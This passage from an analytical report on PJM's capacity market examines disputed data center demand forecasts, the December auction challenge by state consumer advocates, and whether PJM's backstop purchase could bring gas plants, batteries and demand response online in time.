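| The developer delayed it | It appears after 2028 | PJM postpones a purchase it may still need |
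| The utility left it out to reduce its bill | It appears on time | PJM is short of capacity |

PJM's new registry of large loads could help identify the last group, because it will show which projects keep moving toward opening after a utility has left them out.

Customers' advocates are looking for other ways to reduce the bill. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel estimated that the purchase could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs, as Azhar (2026) reported in *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*. The office's *Immediate action needed to protect customers from data center-driven costs* asked state regulators to require data centers to reduce their power use at peak times unless they have made binding commitments to pay those costs. The data centers subject to this requirement could then qualify for one of PJM's opt-outs, which would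 lower Maryland's share without anyone having to decide whether the forecast was wrong.

### The dispute over the December auction

The forecast also affects the base auction. On August 28, Maryland's advocate asked PJM to let the utilities' September figures change the requirement for 2029/2030. Otherwise PJM would buy capacity in December using a forecast it was about to replace.

Mills (2026), now PJM's chief executive, refused four days later. He expected PJM's connect and manage filing to remove new data centers without their own supply from the auction anyway. He also wrote that changing the forecast would require a FERC waiver, which would make the auction schedule uncertain. He added that a modest cut to the forecast would not lower bills because the price would stay at the cap.

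FERC rejected most of the connect and manage filing in October, which removed the first reason. The argument about the cap is stronger. Under the July auction's demand curve, the price would have fallen below $325/MW-day only if supply had exceeded the requirement by about 1% or more. With the supply PJM secured, the requirement would have had to be more than 8,000 MW lower for that to happen. The 6,200 MW reduction implied by the Jefferies figure would not have been enough.

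Customers would save money if PJM removed much more demand, and the advocates requested this next. On November 27, Maryland's office and its counterparts in Delaware, Illinois, Ohio and Pennsylvania asked FERC to postpone the auction, due to open on December 9, and order a separate one for data centers, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). Going ahead with the auction could cost an extra $5 billion to $10 billion, according to Voltgrid News' *PJM Capacity Auction Delay* (2026).

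The top of that range looks high. If the price fell from the 2029/2030 cap to the floor, customers would save about $7.9 billion on the amount of capacity PJM bought in July. For customers to save $10 billion, PJM would also have to buy less capacity.

A finding by PJM's market monitor supports the advocates' concern about forecasts. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reported that, according to the monitor, forecasts of unbuilt data centers had raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centers had raised them by 4%.

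PJM's lawyers called the November request a "sweeping change" that FERC could not resolve in an emergency proceeding less than two weeks before the auction. Conboy added that a postponement would disrupt the markets and that removing data center demand could weaken reliability. The advocates replied that PJM would still have two and a half years before the delivery year. PJM's objection to redesigning an auction at such short notice is fair, but it has less excuse for not using newer forecasts, since Maryland had asked for that in August.

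### Evidence that the demand is real

Data centers have not fallen short of PJM's most recent short-term forecast. In its annual accuracy report, PJM (2026) compared the data center demand it had forecast for July 2025 with what utilities measured. These are the four zones with published figures for both:

| Zone | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | +12% |
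| American Electric Power | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | −2% |
| Commonwealth Edison | 546 MW | 623 MW | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 MW | 255 MW | −12% |
| Total | 7,566 MW | 8,167 MW | +8% |

This is good evidence against the idea that data center demand is mostly imaginary, but it doesn't test the forecast for 2028. PJM made the 2025 forecast only six months ahead, when most of the data centers were already running. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) also asked whether PJM had measured the forecast and actual demand on the same basis, and whether the actual figures came from the hour when the whole system peaked.

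The growth is also moving to areas with less of a record of forecasting large loads. Dominion's zone had 68% of PJM's data center demand in July 2025, but PJM expects it to have about 36% of large-load demand in 2030. Several utilities reported large loads for the first time in the 2026 forecast, so PJM has no earlier predictions from them to check.

Counting only firm projects can make a forecast too low. A very large data center can start drawing power within 12 to 18 months, so a project with a contract signed in early 2027 could open in 2028, even though PJM had left it out of the forecast.

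*PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility commission of what could happen if demand keeps growing and supply doesn't keep up. In the study's worst case, PJM would have shortages on more than 13 days a year, about 130 times its standard of one day in ten years.

The measure counts any day with a shortage, however short or small, so it doesn't mean 13 full days without power. The study is a strong warning about connecting data centers without enough supply, but it assumes the growth in demand, so it can't show whether the forecast is right. PJM and the states would probably delay connections or cut off some data centers before they accepted such frequent shortages.

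### Is it worse to buy too much or too little?

At the purchase's average price limit of $555/MW-day, one megawatt of capacity costs about $202,600 a year. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many hours of power cuts the capacity prevents and who would otherwise lose power. The costs per megawatt-hour in this table are assumptions.

| Who loses power | Cost per megawatt-hour | Hours of cuts a year that justify the capacity |
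|---|---|---|
| Homes and ordinary businesses | $20,000 | About 10 |
| Data centers with backup generators | $400 | About 500 |

If PJM already meets its reliability standard, another megawatt is very unlikely to prevent ten hours of cuts a year. In the Pennsylvania study's worst case, shortages averaging one hour a day over the 13 days would be enough to justify buying that megawatt. But if PJM could reliably cut off data centers first, it could safely buy much less capacity, because each hour of cuts would cost little. FERC's rejection of connect and manage therefore strengthens the case for buying more.

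If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW and needed only 630 MW, the excess would cost about $1.26 billion a year. If peak demand grew as PJM's long-term forecast projects, by about 66 GW in ten years, or 6.6 GW a year, it would use up the excess in about a year. At a quarter of that pace, it would take about four years. If the demand never came, customers could pay roughly $15 billion over 12 years, less whatever they saved from lower auction prices.

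Buying too little is harder to correct, because PJM could make another purchase but the new plants would take years to build. Until then, the whole region would face higher prices and a greater risk of blackouts. If PJM bought too much, the top-up payments for unneeded plants would fall mainly on the areas that had forecast the growth.

In *Key Implications of PJM's Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process*, Ascend Analytics expects capacity markets to alternate between surplus and shortage, depending on whether special purchases like this one add supply faster than demand grows. On that view, PJM is unlikely to buy exactly the right amount, and a modest surplus would cost less than a shortage as long as demand keeps growing.

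PJM loses little by waiting until April to set the target, since it will have a new forecast by then and most of the proposed plants would not open until the early 2030s. The greater danger is that distributors will leave out projects that are going ahead, because bills in their areas will now depend on what they report. PJM could check their numbers against Charles River Associates' independent forecast.

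## Would the plan add new plants in time?

Some new plants could be running by the June 2032 deadline, but very few would help in 2028/2029, the delivery year whose shortfall sets the size of the central purchase. PJM expects to name the winners on May 10, 2027, less than 13 months before that delivery year begins and just over two years before it ends. That is too late for almost any plant that a developer hasn't already started.

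The capacity developers would have to build depends on the technology, because PJM counts only accredited capacity. In this table, the gas rating is PJM's figure for its reference turbine in 2028/2029, and the battery rating is the one Lahvis and colleagues quote. The ratings for solar and demand response are assumptions.

| Resource | Accredited capacity per 100 MW | Needed to fill 6,831 MW | Needed to fill 630 MW |
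|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | 79 MW | 8,600 MW | 800 MW |
| Eight-hour battery | 70 MW | 9,800 MW | 900 MW |
| Solar farm | 10 MW | 68,300 MW | 6,300 MW |
| Demand response | 90 MW | 7,600 MW | 700 MW |

### Gas plants

A developer who wins in May 2027 will have almost 61 months until the deadline. PJM's estimate of 44 months for a gas turbine plant would leave more than a year to spare, but the wait for a turbine could use up that time. Aurora Energy Research's *PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) cites reports that delivery takes five to seven years, longer than PJM's figure of nearly three to four. If delivery takes five years, a turbine ordered on the day of the results would arrive three weeks before the deadline. The gas plants most likely to open on time are therefore those whose developers ordered turbines before they knew whether PJM would buy anything.

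A winning bidder could also finish its gas plant and still be waiting for fuel, because PJM asks gas bidders only for notice of a pipeline expansion.

Connection costs also vary widely. Aurora compares the estimates for two gas plants that CPV proposed, which were $86 per kilowatt (about $180 million) for a 2,100 MW plant and $878 per kilowatt (about $1.3 billion) for a 1,475 MW plant. CPV withdrew the smaller project, even though PJM had put it on a fast track.

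Even successful projects can take a decade. The developer of the 1,100 MW Trumbull gas plant in Ohio first proposed it in 2015, and it started up in December 2025 (Cricco, 2026, *PJM States Urge Action as Delays Threaten Reliability*).

### Batteries, solar and wind

Batteries need no fuel supply and are quicker to build. In October 2026, PJM accepted two battery projects from the energy company Engie for faster connection studies and expected them to open in mid-2029, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Accepts First Expedited Interconnection Track Projects* (2026). The two projects total 1,660 MW.

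That program allows three years from application to opening, with about ten months to reach a connection agreement and the remaining 26 or so to finish getting permits and build. PJM expects to complete agreements in February 2027 for the second group in its reformed queue. If a battery in that group also opened 26 months after its agreement, it would open around April 2029, after the winter of the 2028/2029 delivery year.

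Projects in the next group are further behind. PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026) reports that 617 projects, 265 of them storage, entered the first phase of study on September 28. PJM expects their reviews to take one to two years. Batteries in this group could meet the 2032 deadline, but they have almost no chance of helping in 2028/2029.

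PJM excluded batteries that share an existing plant's grid connection from the central purchase, although they are one of the quicker options. PJM's process for sharing connections has produced little, while the Midcontinent Independent System Operator is studying about 15 GW of such projects and the Southwest Power Pool about 14 GW, mostly batteries (Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes option to jumpstart surplus interconnection pathway*).

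PJM has cleared solar, wind and battery projects totaling more than 50 GW to connect, according to Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*, but developers may never build many of them. Cricco found that nearly 11 GW of the 12 GW or so due to open before 2028 was renewable. If all 11 GW were solar farms accredited at 10%, they would provide only 1.1 GW of capacity. Onshore wind is rated higher than solar but lower than gas.

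Connection costs for these projects have risen too. Aurora puts the median estimate in the second group at about $320 per kilowatt for solar, four times the earlier level, and $160 for wind, seven times the earlier level. PJM has also told FERC that the loss of tax credits is probably a serious obstacle for both.

Synapse Energy Economics' *The Next Decade in PJM*, a study for Advanced Energy United, argues that renewables, storage and demand response can come online faster than new gas plants. The evidence supports this for batteries and demand response. Solar's speed matters less, because matching a gas turbine's accredited capacity takes almost eight times as many megawatts of solar.

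### Upgrades and demand response

An upgrade uses a site that already has a grid connection and usually a fuel supply. LS Power plans to add 455 MW to its Hunterstown gas plant in Pennsylvania by mid-2029 (Howland (2026), in *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*). At a 79% rating, that would provide about 359 MW of accredited capacity, more than all the upgrades in the July auction combined. But owners need suitable plants to upgrade, and the small total in that auction suggests that few have large projects ready.

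Demand response has the best chance of helping by June 2028, because an aggregator can sign up customers without waiting for a turbine or a connection study. The main obstacle is PJM's requirement that those customers commit for 15 years. Demand response in the 2027/2028 auction was also about 100 MW lower than a year earlier, according to Aurora, even though the price was slightly higher.

Some closed plants could also return by 2028 if their equipment is still in good condition. Together with demand response and small upgrades, they might fill much of a 630 MW gap, but they seem very unlikely to fill a gap of 6,831 MW.

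### Why winners get no priority in the queue

Projects that win in the purchase will have to go through PJM's standard grid-connection process, because PJM decided not to create a special one. PJM also won't speed up its studies for projects with private contracts.

Giving winners priority would affect the other projects in the queue. PJM studies projects in groups because the grid upgrades one plant needs depend on which others connect nearby. If PJM moved a winner ahead, it might have to repeat studies and change other developers' costs. Repeated studies and cost changes are what made the old queue so slow. A project could also gain an advantage over better-prepared competitors just by offering a low price.

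The drawback is that PJM could select a plant that it can't connect on time. PJM has instead tried to reduce this problem for all projects. Its November plan for a joint one-year review of power plants and large loads would halve study time (PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026)). PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027, about two weeks after bidding is due to open. Miller's *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026), written for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues that the plan would slow new connections. Either way, a power plant that entered a new one-year study in 2027 would be unlikely to open before 2029 or 2030.

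### What the two fast tracks add

PJM has two programs for connecting projects it considers especially useful. In early 2025, the Reliability Resource Initiative let developers add projects to a group that PJM was already studying. PJM judged 89 projects eligible and selected 51, with a total output of 11.8 GW before accreditation, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026).

Aurora found that only about 4 GW of the selected projects' accredited capacity was due before 2029. By February 2026, developers had withdrawn 2.5 GW of accredited capacity from the program, which Aurora attributes to high costs or construction problems. A place in an earlier study group evidently isn't enough to keep a project going if it is too expensive to connect or build.

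The newer program, the Expedited Interconnection Track, opened on July 31, 2026. PJM can accept up to ten projects a year in 2026 and 2027. Each project must provide at least 250 MW of accredited capacity, open within 36 months of applying, and have a commitment from the relevant state or local authority to speed up its siting decision.

PJM told FERC that it needs about 3 GW of new capacity a year. Ten projects of the minimum size would provide 2.5 GW, so the track could supply most of that if PJM filled all ten places and the developers finished on time. Pennsylvania's governor thought ten a year was too few. PSEG objected that developers would have only about two years after signing a connection agreement to get the remaining permits and build, which it considered unreasonable for many gas plants.

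The first three projects seem to support PSEG's argument. They are the two Engie batteries and the Hunterstown upgrade, and none is a new gas plant. LS Power, which owns Hunterstown, had protested that the 250 MW minimum would exclude most upgrades. All three projects are due in mid-2029, just after the 2028/2029 delivery year ends.

### How much of the longer shortage could the purchase cover?

In June 2026, before the second auction shortfall, Aurora Energy Research's *The Road to Reliability* (2026) predicted a shortfall of 5.8 GW for 2028/2029. The actual shortfall was 6.8 GW. The report projected that higher accreditation ratings would add 5.8 GW of supply and new resources only 0.9 GW, while retirements would remove 2.2 GW.

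Aurora also estimated that PJM would need about 30 GW of new accredited capacity by 2031/2032. The July target would cover less than a quarter of that. The estimate uses PJM's January 2026 demand forecast. If utilities' later cuts to projected demand prove correct, the estimate is probably too high, but the central purchase would also shrink.

In a February report, Aurora put the need at 24 GW by 2030 and 55 GW by 2035, assuming that nobody added new supply and that plants closed as announced. It calculated that the $15 billion mentioned by the Department of Energy would pay for 6.5 GW of efficient gas plants (5.5 GW accredited) if contracts covered all of the plants' costs. The same money would pay for 10.6 GW if contracts covered only capacity and owners kept their energy earnings. PJM later chose capacity-only contracts, though without a fixed budget.

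PJM would miss its reliability standard every year from 2027 through 2030 even in the middle case of the September 2026 study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission. That case uses PJM's forecast and assumes no further policy changes. By 2030, shortages would be nearly six times as frequent as the standard allows. When the researchers removed new data centers from the model, PJM met the standard.

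### Would data centers take the new supply first?

The real estate services company CBRE argued in April that PJM might find little left to buy. CBRE's *PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) counted less than 5 GW of gas plants and batteries in the queue that were due by June 2031, the deadline at the time. Another 8.7 GW of gas plants had reportedly secured equipment. Even if all of these opened on time, they would fall short of PJM's 15 GW target.

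CBRE expected data centers to sign private contracts for most or all of this supply, because they were in a hurry and could pay high prices. PJM would then have to rely mainly on demand response and on small generators or batteries at customers' sites.

PJM has since changed the plan, which weakens this argument. Developers have another year to finish, and the central purchase now needs at most 6,831 MW, perhaps far less. If data centers contracted for 10 GW of CBRE's 13.7 GW, the remaining 3.7 GW would still be several times the lowest estimate of what the central purchase needs.

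But CBRE is probably right that PJM may be left with projects that data centers turned down because of their location, cost or chances of finishing. A data center can pay more than $555/MW-day and offer a contract that lasts a full 15 years from the day a plant opens. In the spring, companies described large-load projects totaling about 40 GW to Charles River Associates, so the best plants should have plenty of potential buyers.

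### Would developers build these plants anyway?

PJM's rules require supply to be new, but they don't require a developer to show that it needed PJM's contract to build. A battery that was going to open in 2029 anyway could still win a commitment lasting until 2043. Customers would pay more for it without getting any extra capacity.

The best evidence that the contracts would lead to new building is Aurora's June estimates of the capacity payments that plants opening in Ohio in 2030 would need. An efficient gas plant or a four-hour battery would need about $500/MW-day, and a simpler gas turbine plant would need $619. Both figures are far above the $325 cap in the July auction.

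Aurora also found that a long contract lowers the price a developer needs, because investors accept a lower return when payments are guaranteed. It discounted contract revenue at 8%, which gave a break-even price of about $500/MW-day. At 11%, the rate it used for market revenue, the break-even price would be about $600/MW-day. The contract could therefore determine whether a plant is worth building. Aurora calls its estimates a lower bound. It also assumed a 15-year contract, but a plant that opens in June 2030 would get 13 years under PJM's current rules.

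A contract might also help many projects that already have connection agreements get built. According to FERC's order, PJM had received 324 GW of connection requests since 2020. Developers had withdrawn 217 GW, and 77 GW had connection agreements, of which only 23 GW was in service. Many of the other 54 GW may lack financing or a buyer, and these are the plants that the purchase could most plausibly bring into service by 2032.

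In its February model, Aurora assumed that the purchase would bring in about 6 GW of gas plants between 2032 and 2034. Lower capacity prices in the model led other developers to build 3 GW less by 2035, leaving a net gain of about 3 GW. If customers paid $230/MW-day above the market price for the 6 GW, they would pay an extra $460 a day for each megawatt of net gain.

That result is more relevant to the mid-2030s than to the next few years. The current shortage of turbines limits what developers can build at any price, and they can't cancel plants that they wouldn't have finished anyway. The shortage also means that a contract for a plant in Ohio may just take a turbine from another project, which would add capacity to PJM's region only if the other project was outside it, for example in Texas.

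The purchase is also less likely to add new plants if its target is small. The three fast-track projects must together provide at least 750 MW of accredited capacity, more than the 630 MW that PJM might need. Their developers could offer that capacity in the central purchase if they haven't already sold it, and PJM's preference for early plants would rank the projects near the top. These projects could then fill the purchase before PJM reached any that weren't already going ahead. A target of 6,831 MW would be harder to fill but more likely to support plants that need the contract.

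Long contracts can't remove the other obstacles. In a statement on the price cap, a FERC commissioner wrote that market prices "cannot do the job alone" and that states had to help through permitting and their own purchases. New Jersey, for example, has chosen three battery projects totaling 355 MW under a separate state program.

### How the plan could change ordinary auction prices

Winners offer their capacity at a price of zero in later base auctions, so a plant that wouldn't otherwise have been built adds to supply and can lower the price for everyone.

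However, while the region is very short of capacity, the first new megawatts do not affect the price. In July, PJM secured less than 96% of its requirement. Even without the price cap, it would have needed about 5,300 MW more to reach the sloping part of its demand curve, where the price begins to fall. Each further 1,000 MW would then have lowered the price by more than $70/MW-day. With the cap, PJM would have needed still more capacity before the price began to fall.

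Lower capacity prices help customers but discourage other companies from building plants. In Aurora's model, the purchase cut prices by up to $52/MW-day in the mid-2030s. Aurora then assumed that the intervention made investors more nervous, raising the cost of capital for other new plants by two percentage points. Under that assumption, capacity prices were higher by the end of the 2030s than they would have been without the purchase. PJM's own economist has raised the same concern about repeated intervention.

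CBRE expects private contracts to raise prices by taking new plants out of the auction while other customers still compete for scarce supply. That depends on whether the data center's demand leaves the auction too. The shortage gets worse if the plant leaves but the demand stays, but if both leave or both stay, and the plant covers the data center's whole need, the balance of supply and demand for everyone else doesn't change.

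But a private contract doesn't have to take a plant out of the auction. The owner can keep selling the plant's capacity there and settle the difference with the data center. PJM's connect and manage proposal would have required new supply to sell in an auction before it counted. CBRE's warning is therefore more convincing if a contract attracts a data center that wouldn't otherwise have come and the plant would have opened anyway. Existing customers would then lose capacity they could have relied on. On the sloping part of the demand curve, losing 500 MW this way would raise the price by about $35/MW-day, or nearly $1.8 billion a year on the amount PJM bought in July.
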